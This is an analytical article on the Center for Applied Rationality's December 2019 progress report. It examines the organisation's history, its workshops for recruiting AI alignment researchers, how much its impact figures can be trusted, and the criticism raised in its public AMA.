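# CFAR's December 2019 "Progress Report & Future Plans"

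## What CFAR was and what the report said it had done

*CFAR: Progress Report & Future Plans* is a short report by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a small Californian nonprofit that ran residential workshops on reasoning. It appeared in December 2019 on LessWrong, a public forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. It covers CFAR's work in 2018 and 2019 and its plans for 2020, and ends with a request for donations and job applicants. When the report appeared, about half of CFAR's workshop output was devoted to finding and training people for alignment research, meaning technical work on making advanced AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

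Adam Scholl, a member of CFAR's staff, wrote the report. The archive at GreaterWrong (2019), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists it under Scholl's name at 06:19 UTC on 19 December, which was still the evening of 18 December in California. About ten hours later Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, opened an "ask me anything" session (AMA) on LessWrong. The two posts are easy to confuse because Salamon's opening text for CFAR's *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019) linked to the report and named Scholl among the people who would answer questions. Scholl also posted links to both on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (GreaterWrong's EA Forum listing, 2019).

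Scholl wrote much of the report in the first person, and the opinions marked "I think" or "it seems to me" are Scholl's, while the figures are CFAR's. Salamon likewise told AMA readers that staff would give their own views and might disagree with one another. Most of the public argument happened in the AMA, which drew 324 comments by GreaterWrong's count, compared with five on the report.

CFAR edited the report on 29 December, after the main day of questions. The edit added a plan to publish the workshop handbook, which only alumni had received until then, and a mention of CFAR's mistakes involving Brent Dill. Dill was an alumnus whom CFAR had banned in 2018 after public allegations of abuse that it considered credible.

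Scholl introduced the report as the first in a series of year-end updates, with mission, finances and impact to follow. The series accompanied a fundraiser. On 30 December, CFAR's executive director, Timothy Telleen-Lawton, wrote in *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser* (2019) that the appeal would run to 15 January, that the posts on plans and finances were out, and that Dan Keys would write about metrics and Salamon about the mission. The report was therefore written to raise money, which is a reason to treat its good news with caution.

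### Where CFAR came from

CFAR began as an offshoot of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research group in Berkeley. According to a New York Times account quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about the risks of AI and often dismissed them. In 2011 Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to figure out what to do about that.

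CFAR's legal entity dates from July 2011, when it was called the Feynman Foundation. It took its present name a year later, two months after MIRI announced the name in one of its progress reports. EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* reproduces a passage in which CFAR gives 2012 as its founding year and names Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as its founders. CFAR remained tied to MIRI. Salamon became CFAR's president at the end of 2016, and her MIRI staff page, *Anna Salamon*, also lists her as a director of MIRI.

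After some experimental "minicamps", CFAR began selling workshops in 2013. Salamon recalled in CFAR's AMA that the early ones had worked only for people who already knew the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on reasoning. By the end of 2013, CFAR was telling donors that a local politician, a police officer and a Spanish teacher had come without that background and left happy. CFAR was deliberately trying to make workshops that would work for people who thought in more varied ways than the typical LessWrong reader.

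CFAR's standard workshop became known as the mainline workshop. In late 2019, CFAR described these workshops on its website as immersive four-and-a-half-day retreats, with training in forming accurate beliefs, handling intellectual disagreement, staying motivated without self-deception, and getting things done. Most had around 32 participants, according to Timelines Wiki, and 909 people had attended a workshop by July 2017.

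One of the better-known techniques is "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a further claim that both their positions depend on, so that settling it would change one person's mind. When CFAR published a write-up in 2016, it wrote in its *Updates Archive* that the technique had forced it to rethink much of its curriculum. None of this is about AI, and a person could attend a mainline workshop and then return to an unrelated job, such as teaching Spanish.

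### The change of focus in December 2016

On 3 December 2016, three years before the report, Salamon (2016) announced in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR would focus its work on existential risk, and on AI in particular. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

Plenty of people, she wrote, were by then willing to endorse AI safety. She thought the effort was limited instead by the quality of people's thinking, both individual and collective. That made teaching reasoning a more sensible response than publicity, and the people to teach were the fairly small number already working on the problem or likely to. She named AI and machine learning researchers and students who cared about the issue, people in effective altruism who were choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works in confusing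 domains. She suspected that these people would add the most to humanity's odds of survival per dollar CFAR spent.

CFAR had opinions about AI strategy and was somewhat tempted to spread them. Salamon rejected this, arguing that making AI safe is a research problem and that "nobody, today, has copyable opinions that will get us there." CFAR would instead teach general thinking skills and let people reach their own conclusions.

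She called this "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of forecasts. For a single yes-or-no forecast the score is (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 90% to something that happened scores 0.01, and one who gave it 50% scores 0.25. Lower scores are better, so boosting a Brier score means forecasting worse, as a commenter, Jonah Sinick, pointed out the same day. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, which depends much more on the bottleneck claim. Salamon presented that claim as CFAR's working belief and did not defend it at much length.

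In a comment on the forum copy of CFAR's announcement, one former participant wrote that they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was, or at least seemed, separate from MIRI. They said they were 100% behind rationality but very sceptical of MIRI's work on AI. Another reader agreed that good reasoning mattered for AI safety, and disliked the merger of the two for exactly that reason. This reader argued that an organization with AI safety as its stated aim would put more pressure on participants to accept that AI safety was important, when the point was to have them think it through. They would have preferred one organization for reasoning in general and another for reasoning about AI.

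That objection is serious because CFAR's promise not to push its opinions depends on people feeling free to disagree, and a declared mission makes that harder whatever the instructors intend.

A third commenter asked whether anyone would still run workshops for the general educated public. Salamon replied that CFAR would, at least for now, with less direct focus but probably a similar amount of development work. Her reasons were that an independent community of people interested in rationality was good for the craft and that CFAR still relied on workshop fees for part of its budget.

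Salamon left the question of how much of a change the announcement was for a later post. Concern about AI was why she had taken up the project, and in July 2015 CFAR had run the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP), a course of nearly three weeks for possible alignment researchers. The announcement made an existing priority official and put it ahead of CFAR's other work. A year later, in a fundraising appeal summarized in its archive, CFAR told donors that special programs such as the summer fellowship produced a disproportionate share of its impact compared with mainline workshops. The first of a new kind of workshop followed two months later, in February 2018.

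### The mix of workshops in 2018 and 2019

The new workshops were AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), which CFAR ran with MIRI to recruit and train technical people for alignment research. In its May 2018 newsletter, CFAR still called them "Rationality and AI Risk for Programmers" and reported that it had run two. There had been eight by the end of that year, according to Timelines Wiki, and many more followed in 2019.

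CFAR took on these programs without expanding. It reported that its total number of workshop-days, including programs it ran with others, stayed roughly constant over three years. From 2018 on, about a third of staff time went to AIRCS. That figure is an estimate from the mix of workshops. Scholl explained in a footnote that staff time by goal roughly follows the distribution of workshops by type, because most of the work between workshops goes into preparing them. Including MSFP, about half of CFAR's workshop output over the two years went specifically to recruiting and training people for technical safety research, which would put MSFP at roughly a sixth. The 2019 MSFP brought together 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers for 14 days, according to CFAR's August newsletter (CFAR 2019).

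If the total held steady while AIRCS took up a third of it, other work must have shrunk, probably mainline workshops most of all. CFAR ran five of these introductory workshops between February and May 2017. In 2018 it ran two between January and April and scheduled the next for September, because the summer was full. The comparison exaggerates the drop somewhat, since the 2017 run was a "sprint" to test the workshop under load. Still, the direction of the change fits the 2016 announcement. So does the survival of mainlines three years later, which Salamon had promised the third commenter.

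Scholl's description of the curriculum's purpose also closely matches 2016. Scholl wrote that CFAR aimed to spread "a particular set of epistemic norms among a particular set of people", not to make the whole population more rational, as its name leads people to think. Epistemic norms are shared standards for how to form and check beliefs.

### Europe, new instructors and a house

The other shift Scholl highlighted was toward Europe. CFAR had taught in Britain as early as 2014, but in 2018 and 2019, 23% of the workshop days it ran or helped run were in Europe. The European events it listed were three mainline workshops, a training for mentors (alumni who volunteer at workshops), one leg of an instructor training, a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and the 2018 session of the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR).

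Five of those seven took place in the Czech Republic. Scholl attributed this to enthusiasm for the Czech community of rationalists and effective altruists, and to help from the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, which handled much of the logistics. The association also hosted a European alumni reunion in 2018 that drew 83 people. It is less clear whether most of the European *days* were spent in the Czech Republic, because Scholl did not divide the 23% by country and ESPR was a long program.

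Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality*, a notice of a $340,000 grant for ESPR, describes the program as a two-week summer workshop for about 40 mathematically gifted students aged 16 to 19. In 2019 CFAR handed it to a new, independent organization under Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher who had helped start the Czech community. CFAR sent one staff member, Elizabeth Garrett, to help with the transition. Scholl reported second-hand that "from what we can tell the program went splendidly".

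CFAR also held its second instructor training, under Eli Tyre and Brienne Yudkowsky. According to CFAR's August newsletter, twenty candidates went through to a second phase, in which they practised the core classes, wrote their own lesson plans and worked on whatever kept them from being fully competent instructors. After two days of rehearsal, a few helped at the July 2019 mainline workshop, where they taught some of the core classes alongside staff and presented two new ones. When CFAR asked participants at that workshop whether they were glad they had come, the average answer was 9.6 out of 10, its best result since January 2016. This is decent evidence that the trainees did not spoil the workshop, but it doesn't show whether anyone reasoned better afterwards.

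Tyre and Yudkowsky wanted candidates to do original research, starting from their own observations rather than received ideas, which was a more ambitious goal than supplying teachers. Scholl thought the course had achieved this to a degree that surprised everyone at CFAR, and credited this partly to a strong group of candidates. The course also gave CFAR a supply of guest instructors.

CFAR also bought a permanent venue, a former bed and breakfast in Bodega Bay, on the Californian coast north of San Francisco. It agreed terms in December 2017, had bought the place by May 2018, and had it running by August, after some months of renovation led by Scholl, Luke Raskopf and Adom Hartell. CFAR credited Scholl, who wrote the report, with starting the search, so he was describing partly his own work when he listed the venue among CFAR's improvements. *The Center for Applied Rationality’s Bodega Bay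 Venue*, a CFAR rental listing, lists 50 beds and a classroom for 40, enough for an ordinary workshop and its staff. Scholl argued that a permanent site made each workshop cheaper and quicker to put on.

The remaining improvements were internal. Scholl reported better systems for operations, budgets and coordination, and new policies on hiring, admissions and conduct after CFAR's investigation of its mistakes over Dill. Scholl also had the impression that staff trusted and respected one another more than they had two years before. An outsider could check that the policies had changed but would have to take Scholl's word for the increase in trust.

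Scholl expected CFAR's strategy in 2020 to look "roughly the same" from the outside, with a similar spread of workshops and continued recruiting for alignment research, especially for MIRI. He defended this strategy on the grounds that CFAR's impact so far had been high. He also wrote that CFAR "still struggles with some pretty basic stuff": it explained itself badly, its staff regularly burned out, and it had only a limited ability to track the effects of its workshops.

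## CFAR's case: the workshops were producing alignment researchers

Scholl's claim that CFAR had been doing a lot of good rested mainly on the careers of workshop participants. CFAR tracked AIRCS graduates into research jobs and counted how many established alignment researchers had attended a workshop. The AIRCS evidence is the more direct test, because the program's purpose was to produce researchers.

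### How AIRCS worked

An AIRCS workshop lasted four days or a little longer, usually at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay. Most participants were programmers, but despite the program's name CFAR also admitted mathematicians, physicists and others with strong technical skills. In its August 2019 newsletter, CFAR offered the workshops to computer scientists "with or without previous interest" in AI safety. The organizers recruited from communities whose ways of thinking seemed to suit AI safety problems. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the program's web page, gives the example of functional programming, which builds software out of mathematical functions. Participants paid nothing, and the organizers covered their flights from anywhere in the world.

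Roughly half of the curriculum was about reasoning and half about the alignment problem. The AI half included forecasting, competing views of where the technical difficulties lie, and possible lines of research. The case for teaching both together is that a programmer can follow an argument about AI risk and still be unable to think calmly about changing careers in response. Scholl wrote that many participants had said a workshop somehow made them comfortable with seriously considering alignment work. Some of the successful alumni CFAR (2017) interviewed for an earlier impact report described a similar change. They could now take the possibility of catastrophe seriously without feeling overwhelmed, and separate the question of how AI would develop from the question of what they wanted to do with their lives.

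Most of the staff were current or former employees of CFAR or MIRI, and the program's main purpose was to help MIRI's research. But it also taught other approaches, including Paul Christiano's "iterated distillation and amplification", a proposal to train a series of AI systems, each of which learns to imitate a person helped by copies of the previous one. Some graduates went on to work at FHI, at the research nonprofit Ought and on OpenAI's alignment team.

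AIRCS also gave MIRI several days to get to know potential hires, which CFAR hoped would raise the average quality of the people MIRI hired. In its year-end appeal to donors, MIRI (2019) wrote that its hires and job trials typically came from AIRCS. It had run eight of the workshops that year and planned ten for 2020. It called the program the best way it knew to start talented people toward becoming productive AI researchers and engineers.

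### The figures

By December 2019, twelve AIRCS graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research. From what CFAR could tell, AIRCS had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine of these cases. MIRI had hired six graduates, with more in the pipeline. Three of the twelve had since left their positions (two internships and one full-time job) and were not working as alignment researchers, though Scholl thought some might return to the field.

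For the wider count, Scholl considered the 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, FHI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and the alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 (58%) had attended a workshop of some sort, and workshops seemed to have had some non-trivial causal role in the careers of at least 15 (23%). Scholl acknowledged that people elsewhere also did alignment research, and chose these five organizations because they made a natural and clearly bounded group.

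These numbers are impressive for a small nonprofit. If they are right, CFAR played a part in the careers of nearly a quarter of the researchers at some of the field's main organizations. They may even be too low. Scholl noted that earlier programs of this kind had often taken a couple of years to show their effects, and half of the sixteen or so AIRCS workshops had taken place within the past year.

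CFAR also had earlier evidence that AI programs were a good use of its time. In 2016 and 2017 it surveyed its 894 alumni. From the answers, CFAR staff judged that 159 of them were on a high-impact path, that this path was much better than their old one, and that CFAR had played a significant role in the change. Staff then scored the size of each change and estimated that a participant in a special AI program gained about 3.3 times as much expected impact as a participant in a mainline workshop. That figure is the average of two estimates, 3.7 and 2.9, which differ in how they credit people who attended more than one program.

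Scholl guessed that about half of CFAR's impact lay outside its effect on people's careers. Participants might reason better about existential risk, AIRCS and MSFP taught technical material that few other places taught, and people probably made useful contacts that CFAR never heard about. He also cited the spread of the word "crux", from CFAR's double crux technique, as a sign of influence on the surrounding culture. He described the evidence for all this as "less legible", and it is hard to see how an outsider could check his guess.

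### How many researchers were extra?

The AIRCS result does not include the number of people who attended. If each of the sixteen workshops had twenty newcomers, the twelve who found research positions would be about one in 27 graduates; if each had ten, they would be about one in 13. A low rate would not necessarily mean the workshops failed, since a handful of good researchers might justify paying for many people's flights. But without the rate, nobody can compare AIRCS graduates with similar people who did not attend.

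That comparison matters because the people who attended the workshops were unusual to begin with. The best evidence is in CFAR's 2017 report, which profiled 22 of its highest-impact alumni, 12 of whom worked on AI safety. All 12 had known about the subject before their first workshop, and for 8 of them it was already a major focus. Staff had marked most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived. The report left out five other high-impact alumni because CFAR didn't seem to have affected their paths much.

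AIRCS may have done better in this respect than CFAR's earlier programs. It was free and recruited among programmers with no previous interest in AI safety, so it ought to have brought in more people who would otherwise never have entered the field. Scholl did not report how many of the nine fitted that description.

The count of 38 researchers who had attended a workshop is even weaker evidence of causation. It shows CFAR's reach within a small community, while only the 15 bear on whether CFAR changed anyone's career. Some of the 38 may already have been working on alignment when they attended, since CFAR had run a workshop for machine learning researchers in 2016 and another at FHI itself. MIRI's close ties to CFAR probably raise the number too. MIRI put its research team at 20, including a recruit due to start in February, which could be as much as 30% of the 66.

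Even there, "non-trivial" is a weak standard. In August 2019, CFAR had reported that eight AIRCS alumni held new full-time jobs in AI safety and that roughly half of them said the workshops had played a *substantial* role. In December the share was nine out of twelve, but the role was now described as "non-trivial". The groups differ somewhat, because the December figure includes internships, but the softer wording probably explains much of the rise. MIRI's use of AIRCS to find and assess candidates also complicates the figure. If a workshop is effectively a stage in hiring, it will have a causal role in almost every hire, just as a job interview does, whether or not it persuaded anyone to enter the field.

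A donor wants to know the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the workshops. Suppose *q* is the chance that a particular researcher would have entered the field anyway. Since that person did enter, we can credit the workshop with 1 − *q* of a researcher, and the sum over all 15 is the expected number of extra researchers. If the workshops raised each person's chance by 10 percentage points, from 90% to 100%, the total is 15 × 0.1 = 1.5. If they raised it by 50 points, the total is 7.5. On the first assumption, the five organizations would have had 64 or 65 researchers without CFAR instead of 66, a barely noticeable difference. On the second, they would have had 58 or 59, and CFAR would have enlarged the field by about 13%. Under the same assumptions, the nine AIRCS cases amount to 0.9 or 4.5 extra people.

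Both assumptions fit the words "non-trivial causal role", and the published figures don't show which is right. Scholl came close to admitting this when he wrote that counterfactuals were hard to estimate with confidence even in the clearest cases, because neither CFAR's staff nor the participants were good at predicting what would have happened if they had never met.

Two of CFAR's own examples show how much *q* can vary. Benya Fallenstein had already collaborated with MIRI on research, and MIRI had discussed hiring her, before she attended a workshop in July 2013. She was reluctant to leave her PhD program for reasons she couldn't put into words. According to CFAR, a conversation with a staff member shortly after the workshop, using CFAR's techniques, helped her work out what was bothering her and see that it was fixable. She became MIRI's first major research hire after it turned to technical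 work. But someone that close to MIRI might well have joined a year later without help. Jessica Taylor looks like a stronger case. In its 2016 case studies, CFAR wrote that her default plan before a January 2015 workshop was to do machine learning research at Google. She focused on her career at the workshop and joined MIRI that August. But she too already belonged to the local rationality community and hoped her work would help with AI safety.

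CFAR had thought harder about this problem than readers could tell from its 2019 figures. In the 2017 interviews, staff asked alumni what "counterfactual you" would be doing without CFAR. They had noticed that people were less likely to give a polite answer to this wording, because it was now more flattering to say they would have done fine on their own. Staff then asked themselves what share of the credit CFAR deserved, from 0% to 100%. If Scholl had published even rough shares like these for the 15 researchers, readers could have added them up.

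A full estimate would also subtract the people whom CFAR diverted from something better. CFAR acknowledged in 2017 that interviewing its most successful alumni would tend to miss these people. The estimate would also need to account for whether somebody equally good would have filled the same job. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), an audit of 17 later training programs, points out that in that case the program has only moved a person around. The evidence on this point mildly favors CFAR. MIRI had set out at the end of 2017 to add around ten research staff in two years, and by December 2019 it had added eight, with a ninth on the way. An organization that falls slightly short of its hiring target probably doesn't have equally good candidates waiting to be hired.

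BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, later tried to estimate how many of its graduates were working in the field because of its course. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* counts 123 graduates working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began. Based on their career plans in 2022 and a survey in 2024, it estimates that 20 of them are doing so only because of the course. That is 19% of the 105 newcomers to the field. The same share of AIRCS's twelve would be two or three people, though this is only a rough guide, since an intensive residential workshop may well do more than a course.

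Other programs lacked a better answer too. None of the 17 in the 2026 audit had published a comparison group, and only two had put caveats beside their headline figures, as Scholl did. The audit suggests an easy way to get a comparison group, which is to track people whom a program narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected and see how many from each group work in the field eighteen months later. AIRCS took applications, so CFAR and MIRI could have tried something similar, although the result would have been noisy with such small numbers.

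### The promised data and an outside survey

In a footnote to the AIRCS figures, CFAR promised more detail "soon" in a document called *2019 Impact Data*. Telleen-Lawton had promised donors a post on metrics by Keys, which was presumably going to draw on that document. There is no sign that CFAR ever published the document. Without it, readers do not know who decided that a role was non-trivial, or on what evidence.

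CFAR had long faced this difficulty. In *Metrics and Milestones*, part of an earlier grant proposal to the foundation Open Philanthropy, it had committed to developing clear metrics within six months of receiving the money and using them to run its programs. The alumni surveys and interviews were a serious attempt at measurement, but in 2019 Scholl still wrote that CFAR often had good reason to suspect an effect without understanding the mechanism well enough to improve it. CFAR planned to hire someone in 2020 to help Keys collect and analyze data.

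The closest thing to outside evidence is a survey Open Philanthropy ran a year later, between September and November 2020. It covered people working on, or interested in, the problems Open Philanthropy considered most important for the long-term future, including AI risk. According to its account of the method, Open Philanthropy invited 242 people whose careers it and its advisers thought especially valuable, paid them $200 each, and received 217 replies. Respondents first described in their own words what had most increased their positive impact on the world, and picked about four top factors. Later they rated 34 organizations, writers and meeting places by name.

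Fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents, or about 8%, named CFAR as a top factor, but answers to this open question varied so much that it still ranked fourth among the organizations, people and writings that Open Philanthropy tracked. Its position depended on how the survey measured influence. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* put CFAR in a "second tier" with OpenAI and LessWrong, below groups such as FHI and the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, which scored well on nearly every measure. Open Philanthropy credited CFAR's place to its mainline workshops as well as its work on AIRCS and the summer program. When respondents named one of the joint programs, Open Philanthropy usually gave CFAR and MIRI half the credit each, as Salamon had recommended.

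So people whom CFAR had not chosen, answering somebody else's questions, named CFAR unprompted as one of the main influences on their lives. This supports Scholl's claim that the workshops mattered to some careers, and makes it hard to believe that they had no effect. The size of the effect is still unclear, because respondents were judging for themselves what would have happened without CFAR, and many of them worked on things other than alignment. Rose estimated that most of the influences they recorded dated from 2015 to 2018, so the survey would miss much of AIRCS. It also consisted mostly of success stories, so it was unlikely to include anyone whom a workshop had put off the field entirely. Respondents reported negative feelings and effects more often for groups associated with the rationality community than for others, though with exceptions, and Open Philanthropy did not publish CFAR's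 own score.

Open Philanthropy also lent CFAR its questionnaire and helped it survey some people whose paths CFAR wanted to understand better, but kept those answers out of its own results. CFAR was evidently still trying to measure its impact in 2020, but the public figures were still those from December 2019.

### What a recruit to MIRI was worth

Even an exact count of extra researchers would not measure how much good they did. Scholl acknowledged that, although workshops had helped other organizations, the benefits had gone disproportionately to MIRI, so readers who thought MIRI's work had low value should lower their estimate of CFAR's value too. For readers who wanted MIRI's research to grow, he called CFAR one of the best available bets for using money to reduce existential risk.

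The advice is sensible but was almost impossible to follow, because MIRI kept most of its research private by default. MIRI's 2019 fundraiser brought in about $601,000 against a goal of $1 million. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) suggests one possible reason is that some donors felt they lacked the information to judge MIRI against other causes. Donors to CFAR had the same problem indirectly.

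The news MIRI did disclose in December 2019 was mixed. Its executive director, Nate Soares, reported "steady progress" but said it had been slower than expected, and he was disappointed not to have more exciting results. Much of the work was in Haskell, a functional programming language, which helps explain why AIRCS recruited functional programmers.

A year later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) gave a much worse verdict. In it, Soares described the private research he had been most excited about as an attempt to find new foundations for AI that people could align. These foundations would not depend on gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections used to train modern machine learning systems. He said the project, begun in 2017, had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether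 to blame the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. MIRI quoted this judgment in its 2024 strategy update.

This weakens CFAR's case considerably. MIRI had hired half as many AIRCS graduates as CFAR counted in all research positions, and it had recruited from the workshops while this project was its largest focus. Some of the staff who had worked on the project left as MIRI moved away from "lines they were particularly suited for". MIRI did not say how many of them had come through AIRCS, but a program that recruited people partly for their fit with one research direction stood to lose much of its value if that direction failed.

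It would be unfair to conclude that recruiting those researchers had no value. Many alignment projects were unlikely to succeed, and a project can be worth trying even if it fails. MIRI also had other projects, including public work on the theory of agents, and some staff were trying to rescue parts of the 2017 program while others moved on to new experiments. The researchers whom workshops had helped toward FHI, CHAI, DeepMind or OpenAI were not tied to MIRI's approach. Their share of the 15 careers therefore matters a good deal, but CFAR did not publish it.

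## The critics' case: hard to check from outside, and hard on some participants

### What CFAR was for

Donors couldn't weigh CFAR's results without knowing what it was trying to do, and CFAR largely agreed with its critics that it hadn't made this clear. In the report, Scholl wrote that CFAR had been "really quite bad" at explaining its goals, its strategy and how its workshops were supposed to help, whether to funders, to effective altruists or even to its own staff. He regularly met people who had dealt with CFAR at length and still had seriously mistaken ideas about it. He blamed this partly on an unusual theory of impact, but mostly on poor communication. CFAR's name probably added to the confusion, since some people took it as a claim to competence in every field.

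People had another reason to expect something broader. When MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, first announced that it wanted to spin off a rationality organization, it talked about exercises for local meetups, high schools and colleges.

When a reader of CFAR's AMA asked what CFAR was for, Salamon's best attempt at an answer was a mock name, the "Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios". Singularity scenarios are futures in which AI far surpasses human abilities and transforms the world. She wrote there that thinking about them is typically more disorienting than losing a deeply held childhood religion. A person who stops believing in God may wrongly conclude that their friends' lives no longer mean anything. CFAR calls this a "bucket error", in which a person treats two separate questions as one, so changing their answer to one also changes their answer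 to the other.

Salamon listed many such confusions about AI that she had seen more than once. In one, a person goes to the beach with friends because resting to prevent burnout is on their to-do list, but they can't enjoy the company because the conversation has nothing to do with the fate of the world. In another, a person wonders whether ordinary moral rules still apply when the stakes are so high. She considered these fixable mistakes that people often make at first and then get over. CFAR's job was to help them keep the true parts of common sense while their picture of the world changed.

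This was also her answer to effective altruists who asked why CFAR didn't run only AI workshops. Mainline workshops, alumni reunions and similar events took up about 30% of staff workshop-days over the two years. Without them, she wrote, CFAR would be like a table with too few legs. It was teaching unusual mental techniques, which she called "tricky and scary", and needed to try them on varied, articulate people who would complain if a technique seemed terrible or disrupted their lives. Techniques developed only on future alignment researchers might not work for anyone else. That is a good reason to keep mainline workshops, but it means paying participants were also helping to test the techniques.

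Salamon's account is clearer than anything in the report. She wrote that "outreach" and "causing career changes" were poor descriptions of AIRCS's main purpose, which was to help people become more oriented and capable when thinking about AI. The report's headline figures, however, count careers. If she was right, CFAR's best numbers measured a secondary effect, and CFAR had no numbers for the main one.

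Two follow-up questions went unanswered in the thread. One reader still didn't understand some of the listed confusions, and asked how CFAR helped people with them and whether Salamon had resolved them herself. Another asked how many of the staff shared her vision. The thread also contains a small example of the communication problem. Salamon had written that staff were joking about the new name, and Eli Tyre, who had co-led that year's instructor training, replied that it wasn't really a joke. Salamon explained that the long name was a joke, but the plan to clarify CFAR's mission, and rename it if necessary, was serious. Tyre had missed this because he had been on leave.

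### Knowledge that stayed in people's heads

Ben Pace, who worked on LessWrong, had a different complaint. He valued the site because its readers shared a way of reasoning that let them build on one another's ideas. He guessed that at least a quarter of participants at CFAR events had not read the Sequences and felt no need to turn what they learned into explicit models that others could use. They might discover valuable things about themselves and still have nothing to add to collective knowledge five years later. He compared CFAR to a private company such as Apple, which makes excellent products but will never share most of its insights.

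Pace's example was Valentine Smith, a CFAR founder who had since left. Smith had written publicly about experiencing enlightenment, and Oliver Habryka of LessWrong had asked for evidence that a third party could verify. Pace thought Smith seemed genuinely confused by the request, and worried that this side of Smith had fitted in at CFAR. The example is weaker than it looks, because another commenter pointed out that Smith had misunderstood Habryka's request, and a former staff member said that people inside CFAR had argued about this for quite a while.

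Salamon called Pace's question her favorite of the session and said that CFAR already intended to move in the direction he wanted. The Sequences had deeply shaped five of the staff, while two had read about a third of them and two had read little. But she distinguished two things that Pace had conflated. Helping to educate people who would go on to produce explicit knowledge was part of CFAR's primary goal, while having its staff produce that knowledge themselves was useful but not the primary goal. She also thought that habits of explicit reasoning were harder to teach to people who came to improve their own lives, because the benefits go mostly to the group and take a long time to appear.

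Scholl made the same defense more briefly, saying that CFAR worked more on helping to create scientists than on doing science. He argued that improving a culture means looking for its blind spots, and that the remedies often come from places the culture distrusts. At AIRCS he kept meeting engineers who wondered whether a claim like "x is good" meant anything. He would point to a nearby tree and ask whether it was strong. The answer depends on whether you mean that the tree is unlikely to fall over or that its molecular bonds are strong. Similarly, a goal can be good by society's standards or by your own present preferences. This comparison often cleared up the confusion, but he expected a whole class on it to make some engineers nervous, because it would look like philosophy.

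On similar grounds, Scholl defended "circling", a group practice in which people describe what they are feeling in the moment and guess at what others feel. He thought many promising people around CFAR were bad at sensing what was going on in someone else's mind. He believed this mattered for research, because people often can't yet put into words their early hunches about which questions are worth pursuing. He admitted that CFAR had for a while employed a few people who seemed to like circling for its own sake and sometimes discussed it in ways that struck him as "epistemically unhealthy". By 2019 CFAR was doing much less of it.

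Salamon answered more fully by distinguishing explicit from tacit knowledge, as AIRCS had been teaching for about a year. Explicit knowledge consists of claims that people can state in words, pass on and check piece by piece. Tacit knowledge lets a person act successfully, and others can see that it works, but words can't fully convey it. "Amy can ride a bicycle" is explicit, while what she does to stay upright is tacit. In mathematics, the validity of a proof is explicit, and the sense of which theorems are worth proving is largely tacit.

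She wanted people to avoid two opposite errors. Someone who gives gut feelings no weight will struggle to do early-stage research, because there is little else to go on, and someone who treats them as established knowledge will end up believing things like "the future can't be that weird". She named Said Achmiz, a persistent critic of CFAR on LessWrong, as someone who leaned toward the first error. Achmiz replied that this was untrue. He said he relied on taste all the time as a designer and that his doubts were about circling.

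Pace found these replies helpful but insufficient. He didn't want randomized trials of everything, and thought it fine to spend years on ideas that one can't yet justify to others. He used the AI researcher Chris Olah's term "research debt", by analogy with the shortcuts that programmers take and must later fix. A research group can take on this debt, but it must eventually produce something that others can build on. MIRI had done this several times. Pace guessed that a new group should go no more than about five years without doing so, and CFAR was nearly eight years old. Until CFAR produced such work, he couldn't tell from outside whether its discoveries were real. Even so, he thought CFAR had done a surprising amount of good and should "definitely be funded".

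I think Pace has the better of this argument because, as he said, being accountable to others is often how people find out whether what they have learned is true. A school for scientists still needs to know which of its lessons work. The defense also leaves readers to judge CFAR by its graduates' careers, and it is hard to estimate how those would have gone without CFAR. At least one piece of direct evidence did favor CFAR. A LessWrong writer replied that they probably wouldn't have begun a series of essays on the mind, the kind of public output Pace was asking for, without CFAR's mentorship training and conversations with Smith.

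### The carpenter and the cabinet

The sharpest exchange on evidence began with a question about furniture. Scholl had given detailed advice on lighting a workshop venue, including the bulbs' color temperature, and Achmiz asked what tests supported it. Scholl had tried many lamps and informally noted people's preferences, but thought a formal study would not be worth the time.

In the discussion that followed, a CFAR instructor said that most of what CFAR knew was "trade knowledge", which staff had built up through long practice, mostly by trial and error, rather than deriving it from tested scientific theories. The instructor compared this to how a carpenter might sort knots in wood into three kinds that need different handling, even if a botanist would divide them differently, because the carpenter only wants to get the job done. Likewise, the instructor claimed only that double crux had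 helped in many disagreements, not that it was the best way to resolve them. The instructor conceded that people who learn this way tend to settle on one set of methods and refine it, even if a quite different set would have worked better.

A critic replied that anyone can check a carpenter's claims by looking at the chairs and tables, without knowing carpentry. CFAR had considerable difficulty producing the equivalent of "a beautifully-made oak cabinet".

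The reply is a good one, because even if tacit knowledge can't be written down, other people can observe whether it works, by Salamon's own definition. In the thread on circling, a commenter suggested testing whether two people who disagree about politics, or about MIRI's approach to AI, can each state the other's view well enough to pass as a believer. The test would compare pairs who circled beforehand with pairs who discussed the subject or did nothing. CFAR could have run a small version of this at almost any workshop.

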